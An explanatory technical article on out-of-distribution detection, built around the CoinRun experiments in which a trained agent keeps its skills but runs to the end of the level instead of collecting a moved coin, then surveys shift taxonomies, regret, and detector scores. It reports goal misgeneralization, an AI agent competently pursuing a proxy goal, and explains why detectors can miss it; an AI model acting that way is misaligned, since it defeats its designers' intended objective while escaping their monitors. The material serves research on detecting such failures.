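# Semantic shift, covariate shift and goal-relevant novelty in out-of-distribution detection

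## The moved coin and what a detector is meant to do

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the branch of machine learning concerned with noticing when a trained model receives inputs unlike its training data. An OOD detector gives each input a novelty score and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Developers want such a detector because they measure a model's performance on familiar data, and that measurement may mean little after a distribution shift, when the model encounters situations that differ from those in training. But how strange an input looks does not reliably predict how much harm it will do. A classifier may correctly label a photograph taken in odd light, while a game-playing agent may fail in a scene where almost nothing has changed. The best-studied example of such a failure comes from a simple video game.

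Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced the game, CoinRun, in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to test how well agents handle levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles stand between them, and touching one is fatal. Collecting the coin brings the only reward. A level ends when the character dies, when it reaches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates every level from a seed number, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited, but the coin is always at the far right. An agent that had learned to run right would therefore earn much the same score as one that had learned to fetch coins.

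Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the coin from the end of the level by moving the coin. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour by trial and error to raise a numerical reward. Their agent, a neural network that received only the pixels on the screen, trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, with 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. The researchers then placed the coin at random reachable spots. The agent cleared obstacles and avoided enemies as competently as before, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The same behaviour appeared across ten random seeds, so it was not an accident of one training run.

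Two further tests narrowed down what the agent had learned. The training method produces an "actor", which chooses the moves, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images from different stages of a level, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a coin made no discernible difference to it. When the team made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. "Move right" therefore describes the actor better than the usual shorthand, "reach the end of the level", although both lead to the same moves on ordinary levels.

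How often an agent misses a moved coin and goes to the end of the level depends on its training levels. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed at random in 0% to 20% of the levels. They then tested the agents on levels with a moved coin and counted a goal failure when an agent missed the coin but still reached the end. The failure rate dropped sharply when only 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin, and it dropped further with more randomization. They separately counted how often agents died or got stuck on levels like those in training.

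An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its raw success rate is weak evidence that it is aiming for them. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often a policy that acts as if the coin were invisible would miss it. The agent trained only with coins at the end did slightly better than this baseline, so it may have been weakly drawn to the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found no such attraction when they replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm, ten seeds and 1,000 test episodes. Their agent earned nearly identical rewards whether or not the coin was visible. In their recordings, published as *coinrun videos*, the agent passes the coin while still dodging monsters, and the episode times out with no reward.

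A later rerun supplies exact figures. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a standard agent on 50,000 moved-coin levels, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude policy that alternated at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues put the gap of 3.63 points down to the trained agent's skill at staying alive, which seems the likeliest reading, since they also watched it jump endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. (They used a different baseline from the 2022 paper, so the two sets of rates do not line up.)

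The 2022 paper gave the first experimental demonstrations, including CoinRun, of a failure that researchers had discussed informally since at least 2016. In a maze where the cheese always lay in the top right corner during training, the agent kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. Variety in training helped less readily than it had in CoinRun. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When tested with a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In a third game, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and keys were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest.

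### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The true goal is what the designer rewards, here reaching the coin. A proxy goal is a different aim that earns the same reward in training, here reaching the end of the level. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a proxy goal. The reward in the coin example was correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which later used the same example, points out that this failure can happen even when the designer specifies the goal perfectly.

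Losing skill is a different failure from pursuing the wrong goal. In slides on their work, Langosco and colleagues show a CoinRun agent that fails because they have corrupted the contrast of its input image. It no longer plays competently towards any goal. Shah and colleagues give a similar pair of cases from a 3D world, where an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and had learned to do so by following an expert partner. The agent got stuck when its view was flipped upside down, but when its partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed capably and accumulated penalties. A stuck or random agent would usually have scored 0 or 1, so in the second case the agent's surviving skill made the outcome worse.

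Telling the two failures apart from behaviour alone takes some care. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what an agent did:

$$P_{\text{goal}}(\tau)=\sum_R w(R)\,P(\tau\mid R), \qquad P_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_d w(d)\,P(\tau\mid d)$$

The first number is the probability of the trajectory if the policy was pursuing a goal, averaged over possible goals $R$ with weights $w(R)$ for how plausible each was beforehand. The second is the same calculation for "devices" $d$, which are policies with no goal. If reward is low and the first number exceeds the second on average, the failure counts as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy walking to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.0674 for one that had lost its way. The calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments.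 Shah and colleagues use a looser definition that covers systems trained by other methods, but it also requires the model to be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would get it to perform well. Neither definition requires finding a representation of a goal inside the network.

For a detector, the cost of the failure matters as much as its name. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measure it as regret, the amount by which a policy's true reward falls short of the best possible policy's in the same situation:

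$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is a level, $\pi$ is the policy, and $V^R$ is the expected total reward under the true goal $R$, with later rewards discounted. A policy of running right has almost no regret on a level with the coin at the end. On Armstrong and colleagues' moved-coin levels, where a coin was worth 1 point, the standard agent missed about 41% of the coins. Its regret relative to a policy that always got the coin would average about 0.41 per level, ignoring discounting.

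That average combines levels where the coin lay in the agent's path, so the agent lost no reward, with levels where the agent ran past the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level "distinguishing" when pursuing the proxy goal can reduce true reward, though a particular policy may not lose any there. Here, a goal-relevant shift is a change that raises the agent's regret under the true goal, however small the change looks. Harmless novelty is an unfamiliar input on which the agent still does well.

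### A score and a threshold

An ordinary OOD detector has no access to regret. It computes a score $s(x)$ from the input $x$, often using the trained network's outputs, and flags $x$ when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold. (Many papers flip the sign, so that a high score means "familiar", but this makes no difference here.) Setting the threshold requires only familiar data. The developer scores a batch of inputs from the training distribution, preferably held back from training, and picks a threshold that lets most of them through, commonly 95%.

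Suppose a developer runs a detector on 20 familiar inputs and gets scores of 1 through 20. A threshold of 19 accepts 19 of them, or 95%, and flags one. Five novel inputs then score 4.5, 17.5, 18.5, 22 and 30. The detector flags the last two.

| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novel inputs (5) | 2 hits | 3 misses |
| Familiar inputs (20) | 1 false alarm | 19 correctly accepted |

The developer set the false-alarm rate on familiar inputs at 5% in advance, but that rate can still be a nuisance. If a detector with this rate scored every frame of a full 1,000-step CoinRun episode, it would flag about 50 ordinary frames.

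AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes the scores without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen novel input scores as more novel than a randomly chosen familiar one. The example has 5 novel and 20 familiar inputs, which make 100 such pairs. The five novel inputs outscore 4, 17, 18, 20 and 20 familiar ones, 79 pairs in all, so the AUROC is 0.79. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. At the threshold the developer set, this detector still misses three of the five novel inputs.

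FPR@95 reports that miss rate, here 60%. The letters stand for "false-positive rate", measured at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%. Liang, Li and Srikant's *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) treats familiar images as the positive class, so a false positive is a novel image that the detector accepts as familiar, not a false alarm as most people would assume. The definition remains in use, for instance in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). A low FPR@95 in this sense means that the detector misses few novel inputs, but it does not guarantee few false alarms beyond the 5% already allowed.

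Some work uses the opposite convention. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors in reinforcement learning, sets the threshold so that the detector catches at least 95% of the anomalous inputs, then counts how many clean ones it also flags. On the toy scores above, the threshold would have to drop below 4.5 to catch all five novel inputs, and 16 of the 20 familiar ones would be flagged. The same detector on the same data has an "FPR at 95%" of 60% by one convention and 80% by the other. Real results differ by similar margins. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) reports both versions, 46.3% and 66.9% for one baseline detector tested on pictures of textures. In what follows, FPR@95 always means the miss rate.

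All these measures depend on someone first deciding which inputs count as novel. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) describes the conventional test, in which novel inputs come from categories the model never trained on and the detector gets credit for each one it flags. CoinRun fits this test badly because the coin, the wall and the monsters all appeared in training, and only the coin's position has changed. Moving the coin changes a small patch of pixels. A new backdrop would change far more of the picture, but an agent that still played well with it would need no warning. We should therefore ask whether a detector whose score and threshold come from training data alone would flag the moved coin, and whether it would avoid flagging a change in the backdrop alone.

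## Kinds of shift, and where a broken correlation fits

Changing the background of a CoinRun level doesn't change which moves are right, but moving the coin does. However, researchers mostly sort distribution shifts by what happens to a classifier's inputs and labels, and the moved coin fits awkwardly into that scheme.

Let $x$ be an input and $y$ its correct answer. The distribution $p(x)$ gives how often each input turns up, and $p(y\mid x)$ gives the probability of each answer for a given input. In a covariate shift ("covariate" is the statisticians' word for an input variable), the inputs change but the answers to them do not:

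$$p_{\text{train}}(x)\neq p_{\text{test}}(x),\qquad p_{\text{train}}(y\mid x)=p_{\text{test}}(y\mid x)$$

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, so a perfect classifier would need no changes, but one trained only on photographs may do badly.

In a semantic shift, inputs arrive from classes that were absent in training. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, write this as a condition on the sets of training and test classes, which must have no member in common:

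$$\mathcal{Y}_{\text{train}}\cap\mathcal{Y}_{\text{test}}=\varnothing$$

If someone shows a fox to a classifier that knows only cats and dogs, neither of its answers is right.

Largely different groups of researchers study the two shifts. According to the survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, covariate shift is mostly used to test whether a model generalizes, and semantic shift to test detectors, because a model should make no prediction about a class it does not know. Factory inspection is an exception, since its detectors look for defects such as scratches, and a scratched part is still the same part. Work on reinforcement learning has a similar split between sensory and semantic anomalies. *COOkeD* (2025) argues that a detector should pick out only semantic shift and treat covariate-shifted inputs as in-distribution, since the classifier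 should be able to handle them. But the classifier may fail on those inputs, as the CoinRun agent does when the coin is moved.

### Where the definitions blur

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky had trouble separating semantic shift from covariate shift when they built ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from 637 classes that do not appear in ImageNet-1K, a standard training set with 1,000 classes. Suppose a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles is shown a cat. The cat belongs to a new class if the classifier learned "dog or vehicle", but if it learned "animal or vehicle", the cat is an unfamiliar example of an animal and should be labelled as one. Yang and colleagues call this a "semantically-grounded covariate shift". The training photographs fit both rules equally well, so they cannot determine which one applies. To avoid such cases, the team broadened each ImageNet-1K class as far as possible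 without overlapping another, and excluded everything the broadened classes covered. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart by eye, which ruled out pairs like violin and viola.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) divides an image's features into semantic features, which determine the label, and covariate features, which do not. But some things, such as "beach" and "snow", are labels in ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K comes, and only backgrounds in other datasets. The paper counts all such labels as semantic and leaves only style, lighting and image alterations as covariate. It also treats both shifts as matters of degree, measured by distance from the training data.

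Papers also define the same terms with different formulas. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines semantic shift as any change in $p(y)$, so a test set with the same classes but twice as many dogs would qualify. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define it as a change in $p(y\mid x)$. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, add that $p(x)$ stays the same. Under a literal reading, a detector that receives only inputs could not detect such a shift, yet their own tests use photographs of held-out classes, which do change $p(x)$. Their formula better fits what *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) calls concept shift, where new knowledge leads people to redraw the boundary between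 two labels.

Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024), in *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, define the shifts without labels. They split an image into a slightly blurred version and the fine detail that the blur removes. A semantic shift changes the distribution of blurred images, while a covariate shift changes the fine detail that accompanies a given blurred image.

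### Classifying the moved coin

CoinRun has no class labels, but the best move in a given situation can stand in for $y$. The situation has to include the whole level, since the coin may be off the screen. The designer rewards collecting coins in both training and testing, so the best move in any given situation stays the same. The situations change, but no new kind of object appears. The moved coin is therefore a covariate shift by the usual definition. Under the rule in *COOkeD*, a detector would be correct not to flag it.

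The training data cannot confirm that $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same for levels with a coin halfway along, because no such level occurred in training. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) makes this part of its definition of covariate shift, in which inputs come from regions that the training data never covered. The answer stays the same in those regions because of the designer's rule that coins give reward, and an ordinary detector has no access to that rule.

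Moving the coin can count as a semantic shift under other definitions. If semantic features are those that determine the answer, the coin's position is one of them, because the right move depends on it. Moving the coin would probably also be a semantic shift under Viviers and colleagues' definition, because a coin several pixels wide would probably survive the blur they apply. None of these classifications depends on whether the agent actually gets the coin.

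It does make a difference in what Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky call failure detection, a more recent framing of the problem. An input counts as in-distribution if the model gets it right and OOD if it gets it wrong. A coin that the agent runs past is therefore OOD, while a new backdrop that it copes with is not. Viviers and colleagues object that every model ends up with its own criteria for rejecting data, even on the same dataset. That seems an advantage for someone who wants to know when one particular agent will fail. The definition is hard to apply in practice, though, because nobody knows at the start of a level whether the agent will get it right.

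### Correlation shift

The CoinRun agent coped with new layouts of obstacles, but a correlation it had learned in training made it fail when the coin was moved. Tamang and colleagues note that models often learn spurious features, which accompany the right answer in training without determining it. Learning such features can be sensible. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) separates invariant features, which keep their link to the label, from environmental features, which vary between settings. It proves that a classifier that uses both can make fewer errors than the best classifier that ignores environmental features, as long as the correlation lasts.

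Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, call the breakdown of such a link correlation shift. Their standard example is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. Colour correlates with the label in training, and the correlation reverses at test, though every colour and digit in the test set also appears in training. They contrast this with diversity shift, in which features take values that appear only in training or only at test, as when a model trained on photographs is tested on sketches.

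To measure the two, they consider features $z$ that do not determine the label. Let $p$ be the training distribution and $q$ the test distribution. The set $\mathcal{S}$ holds the feature values that occur in only one of them, and $\mathcal{T}$ holds those that occur in both:

$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

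Diversity shift adds up the probability of values that appear in only one setting. Correlation shift measures how much the relationship between each shared value and the label changes between settings. It weights each change by the square root of the product of the value's probabilities in the two settings, so values that are rare in either setting contribute little. Both measures range from 0 to 1.

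A correlation shift can be almost invisible. Ye and colleagues found a non-trivial amount between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, a later test set that people can hardly tell from the original but on which networks perform worse. Their method trains a network to tell the two settings apart and computes both measures from the features it learns. Because this requires a labelled batch from each setting, the method can describe a dataset that has already been collected but cannot detect a shift in a single new level.

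*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) treats diversity shift as a generalization of covariate shift and puts correlation shift in a separate category, where a hidden variable drives both the feature and the label. The moved coin can count as either a covariate shift or a correlation shift, depending on what we treat as the input. The right move given the whole level is the same as before, so the change is a covariate shift in that case, but the right move given only the position of the wall has changed, which makes it a correlation shift.

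### A corridor with a coin and a wall

Suppose a corridor has four squares. A coin lies on square $c$, and a painted wall, which the agent can walk past, marks square $w$. The agent picks a square and earns 1 point if the coin is there. In training, $c$ always equals $w$, and all four squares are equally likely. At test, the designer draws $c$ and $w$ independently, again with all squares equally likely.

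| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the coin is on a given square | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Chance that the wall is on a given square | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Chance that coin and wall share a square | 1 | 1/4 |
| Where the coin is, given the wall's square | On the same square | Equally likely on any square |
| Right answer, given both squares | The coin's square | The coin's square |

The coin's position has the same distribution at test as in training, and so does the wall's. A detector that read only one of the two positions would therefore flag test levels as often as training levels, whatever its threshold. The change is detectable only from both positions together. Of the 16 possible pairs, 12 never occurred in training, and those 12 make up three-quarters of the test levels. An agent that always goes to the wall earns 1 point per level in training and an average of 1/4 at test, so its regret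 rises from 0 to 3/4.

Jaziri and colleagues prove a more general result about detectors that reduce each input to a single numerical score. If enough different inputs share a score, the input distribution can change by shifting probability between them without changing how often each score occurs. A test based only on the score then flags inputs from the new distribution at the same rate as familiar ones. In the corridor, a score based on the wall's position is the same whether the coin is at the wall or elsewhere.

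The measures from *OoD-Bench* can be worked out by hand. Take the wall's square as the feature. All four values occur in both settings, so the diversity shift is 0. For each value, the training data put all the probability on one answer and the test data spread it over four, so the differences add up to 3/4 + 3 × 1/4 = 3/2. The correlation shift is therefore

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\tfrac12\times 4\times\tfrac14\times\tfrac32=\tfrac34$$

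If the feature is instead the distance between coin and wall, it was always 0 in training and takes other values three-quarters of the time at test. The correlation shift is then 0 and the diversity shift is 3/8. The same change is therefore either a broken correlation between familiar features or a new value of an unfamiliar one, depending on how one describes the level. A detector could easily flag the moved coin if its representation encoded the distance, but might miss it if the representation encoded the two positions separately.

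Suppose the corridor also has ten background details, each present or absent at random. Training levels can then take 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 equally likely forms, and an agent trained on 1,000 levels has seen at most 1,000 of them. A detector that flagged every unseen combination would therefore flag at least three-quarters of ordinary levels. A better model of the data would learn that the details vary freely while coin and wall go together, and it would flag only exceptions to such regularities. But some of those exceptions don't matter to the agent. If the background was always blue in training, a green one breaks a pattern as firm as the link between coin and wall, yet it doesn't harm the performance of an agent that ignores colour.

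The corridor is harder for a detector than CoinRun in one respect. Training coins in CoinRun were always at the far right, so a detector that measured position within the level would flag a coin halfway along as unusual, even without reference to the wall.

### Levels that separate the goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by what the goals require, with no reference to appearance. Let $R$ be the true goal and $\tilde R$ the proxy goal, and let $V$ again be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

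$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\;\subseteq\;\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Each side of the formula is the set of policies that earn the most reward under one goal. A corridor with the coin at the wall satisfies the formula, as does an ordinary CoinRun level. Training on such levels cannot teach an agent to stop pursuing the proxy, because a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly also earns full reward.

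A level is distinguishing, by a margin $m$, if at least one policy that is best for the proxy has more than $m$ of regret under the true goal:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)>m\quad\text{for some}\quad \pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'}V^{\tilde R}(\pi';\theta)$$

The word "some" means that levels with two equally quick routes to the end, and the coin on only one of them, are included. When the margin is zero, every level is one of the two kinds, but with a larger margin, levels where following the proxy is only slightly worse fall between them.

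In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, distinguishing levels make up a fraction $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger fraction $\beta$ of deployment levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues focus mainly on cases where $\alpha$ is close to 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1. In the corridor, $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 3/4 for any margin below 1 point. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of at most 0.02, made goal failures much rarer.

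Changing the backdrop, even drastically, leaves a level non-distinguishing if the coin is still at the end. The new backdrop could still reduce the agent's reward by confusing it so badly that it dies, but that is a loss of skill. The classification of levels covers only losses from pursuing the wrong goal, while regret includes both kinds of loss.

### Dissimilarity and regret

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz et al., 2021; first appeared in 2020) separates how unfamiliar a situation is from the loss it causes. A dissimilarity function measures how far a new state is from all past experience, and the state counts as novel when that distance exceeds a threshold. Regret, which measures the loss, is computed for each action rather than for a whole policy. It is available only afterwards, and only someone who knows the true state of the world can compute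 it exactly.

The researchers tried this on CartPole, a standard control problem in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent sees the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, but not the strength of gravity, the force of its own pushes, or any sideways force on the cart. It chooses each push by simulating what would happen next, and its simulation keeps the original physics even after the researchers change the environment. Their dissimilarity measure is, in effect, the average squared error in the agent's predictions of the next state.

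Prediction errors grew as the researchers moved either the push force or the sideways force further from its original value. But within reasonable limits, the agent balanced the pole just as well with a changed push force or changed gravity, although its simulations were wrong. Performance suffered only at the extremes, where a push was too weak to counter gravity or strong enough to topple the pole at once. A sideways force lowered performance, and a larger one lowered it more. Boult and colleagues explain that a sideways force changes which way the agent should push. A moderate change in gravity presumably alters how fast the pole falls but seldom the right direction to push.

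Crossing dissimilarity with regret gives four cases:

| | Little or no regret | High regret |
|---|---|---|
| Low dissimilarity | An ordinary CoinRun level | A moved coin, compared pixel by pixel |
| High dissimilarity | CartPole with a moderately changed push force | CartPole with a sideways force |

A detector with a threshold on dissimilarity flags the cases in the bottom row, but a developer who cares about the objective wants alarms for those in the right-hand column. The detector's output matches what the developer wants for the sideways force and the ordinary level. How often it matches elsewhere depends on the dissimilarity measure, which Boult and colleagues allow to vary with the task. A measure based on the distance between the coin and the end wall would move the coin case to the bottom row, but someone has to know beforehand that this distance matters. Boult and colleagues warn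 against deciding in advance what matters to a task, because novel states may affect it in unpredictable ways.

Regret also misses some failures. When the sideways force in CartPole exceeds the agent's push, the pole falls whatever the agent does. Reward collapses, but regret stays close to zero because the best possible policy fails too. An operator would surely still want a warning. Regret works for the moved coin because a better policy could have collected it.

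The framework lists many more than four cases because it distinguishes the world, what the agent's sensors deliver, and what the agent itself registers as novel. Boult and colleagues use one of its terms, "nuisance novelty", for novelty on which two measures of regret disagree, one computed from the true state of the world and the other from the observations. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (2021) uses the same definition. The term is easy to misread as a harmless distraction, but Boult and colleagues call the harmless kind, which adds almost no regret, "managed novelty".

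Boult, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D*, later made "nuisance novelty" testable by requiring that the agent's own performance stay within two standard deviations of normal while the regret assigned from the true state of the world moves outside that range. In their example, the cart changes colour but the agent receives only positions and speeds. The agent balances the pole as before, but it is bound to fail if the evaluators also mark it on whether it reports the new colour. A moved coin is not a nuisance in this sense, because it is visible on the screen. A better agent with the same pixels could have collected it, so regret is high whether it is assigned from the pixels or from the true state of the world.

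### What the training data cannot settle

In the corridor, a detector could at least learn that coin and wall belong together and flag a level that separates them. Whether the separation matters depends on what the designer wants the agent to do. Two designers could train agents on identical levels, one rewarding the agent for reaching the coin and the other for reaching the wall. During training, both would give the same rewards for the same actions, so their data would be identical and the same training run would produce the same agent. If that agent goes to the wall, then on a level with the coin elsewhere it fails the first designer completely and does exactly what the second wanted.

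A detector's score is a function $s(x,D)$ of the new input $x$ and the training data $D$. Both are the same for the two designers, so the detector gives the same score and makes the same decision about whether to flag the input, and it must be wrong for one of them. Looking inside the agent's network does not help, because the network is also a product of $D$. Inspecting it might reveal that the agent is heading for the wall, but not whether the designer intended that.

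If the detector flags a share $f$ of the levels that separate coin from wall, it misses a share $1-f$ of the failures for the designer who wanted the coin. For the designer who wanted the wall, it raises false alarms on a share $f$ of harmless levels. The miss rate and the false alarm rate always add up to 1, as they would if the detector flagged levels at random.

A detector can still flag every such level to be safe, and that may be the right policy. If $h$ is the probability that the designer wanted the coin, flagging is worthwhile when $h$ times the harm of a miss exceeds $(1-h)$ times the harm of a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, a 1% chance that the designer wanted the coin is about enough to justify flagging. But $h$ and the two harms come from outside the training data, and a designer who wanted the wall still gets a false alarm on every such level.

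The maze agent that trained on yellow lines and then preferred a yellow gem to a red line is a real case of this kind. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines and not gems. If the designer had wanted yellow things, the same choice would have been correct. A detector could reasonably flag the new maze, since no training maze contained a gem or a red line, but nothing in the training levels or the new picture shows whether the choice was a mistake. Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to one in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour even though several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well.

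This limit differs from the one that Jaziri and colleagues prove. A detector can avoid theirs by recording several statistics about each input instead of one, as they go on to do, but no number of statistics about the input will reveal which goal the designer had in mind. They also cite results showing that no method can learn OOD detection reliably for every possible pair of familiar and novel distributions, so any method must assume something about how the two relate.

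Choosing between the two goals requires information about the objective. The training data can provide it if the goals yield different rewards on some levels, for example because the coin is placed randomly in a small share of them. True reward observed in the new situation can also provide it, though by then the agent may have done some of the damage. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training agents to minimize their worst-case regret. They assume a reliable reward signal on levels that distinguish the goals, but concede that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases. If no such level is available before deployment, they suggest other assumptions, such as an expert whom the agent can ask, for a penalty, when a situation is unfamiliar. A designer can also state the objective explicitly, so that a monitor can check whether the agent is still pursuing it.

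A list of rival goals is weaker information, but it still helps a detector track the distance between the coin and the wall and ignore the background colour. The list does not show whether the designer wanted the coin or the wall, so the two error rates on levels that separate them still add up to 1.

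## What detection scores measure

A detector can flag a coin that lies away from the end wall only if its score depends on where the coin is. Most scores do not use the pixels directly. They use numbers that a trained classifier computes on the way to its answer. The classifier first turns an image $x$ into a representation $h(x)$, a list of numbers called features, usually read from its second-to-last layer. The last layer combines the features into one number for each class, the logit $f_k(x)$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

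$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The main scores use different parts of this calculation, and each amounts to a different question about the input.

| Score | Computed from | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, entropy, energy | Probabilities or logits | Is the model unsure which label applies? |
| Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance | Features | Are the features far from those of the training data? |
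| Deep SVDD | Output of a network trained for detection | Is the point outside a learned sphere? |
| Density model | The input or its features | Is the input improbable? |

As before, a higher score means a more novel input.

### Uncertainty about the label

The simplest score, from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, is the probability of the likeliest class with its sign reversed:

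$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x)=-\max_k p_k(x)$$

A classifier's top probability is, on its own, a poor measure of confidence. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, the top probability averaged 91%. But a detector can work as long as novel inputs get lower probabilities than familiar ones, and the noise usually got lower probabilities than real digits, with an AUROC of 0.90.

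Entropy uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest:

$$s_{\text{ent}}(x)=-\sum_k p_k(x)\log p_k(x)$$

Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have the same maximum as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, but an entropy of 0.67 rather than 0.95. The difference seems to matter little in practice. Hendrycks and Gimpel also measured how far the probabilities are from an even split, which is similar to entropy, and the results closely tracked those of the maximum probability.

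Both scores ignore the overall size of the logits. With three classes, logits of 12, 2 and 2 give exactly the same probabilities as 6, −4 and −4. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed, keeps this information:

$$s_{\text{energy}}(x)=-\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

The two sets of logits have energies of about −12 and −6, so the second input counts as more novel. The paper gives a real example with a familiar photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a picture of a house number. Their top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six novel datasets, replacing the maximum probability with energy lowered the average FPR@95 from 51.04% to 33.01%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the six.

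None of these scores necessarily changes when the coin is moved. An agent that runs right whether or not a coin is in view may choose its next move with equal confidence in both cases.

### Distance from the training features

A classifier can assign a high probability to an input that resembles nothing in training, provided the input lies far from the boundary between two classes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore measured distance among the features. Their method computes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how training features vary around those averages. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

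$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x)=\min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c)$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to changes in directions where the training features vary little. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1 within each class. A change of 1 in the first adds 0.25 to the score, while the same change in the second adds 100.

The method assumes that the features of each class form a roughly Gaussian cloud. Lee and colleagues supported this assumption by showing that assigning test images to the nearest class average classified them about as accurately as the softmax did. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the novel data, the plain score caught 54.51% of novel images at the usual 95% threshold, compared with 32.47% for the maximum probability. Adding a small, calculated change to each image and combining distances from several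 layers raised the method's detection rate to 96.42%.

Nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud. The detector stores the training features and measures the distance from a new input to the $k$-th closest of them, $h_{(k)}$:

$$s_{k\text{NN}}(x)=\lVert h(x)-h_{(k)}\rVert$$

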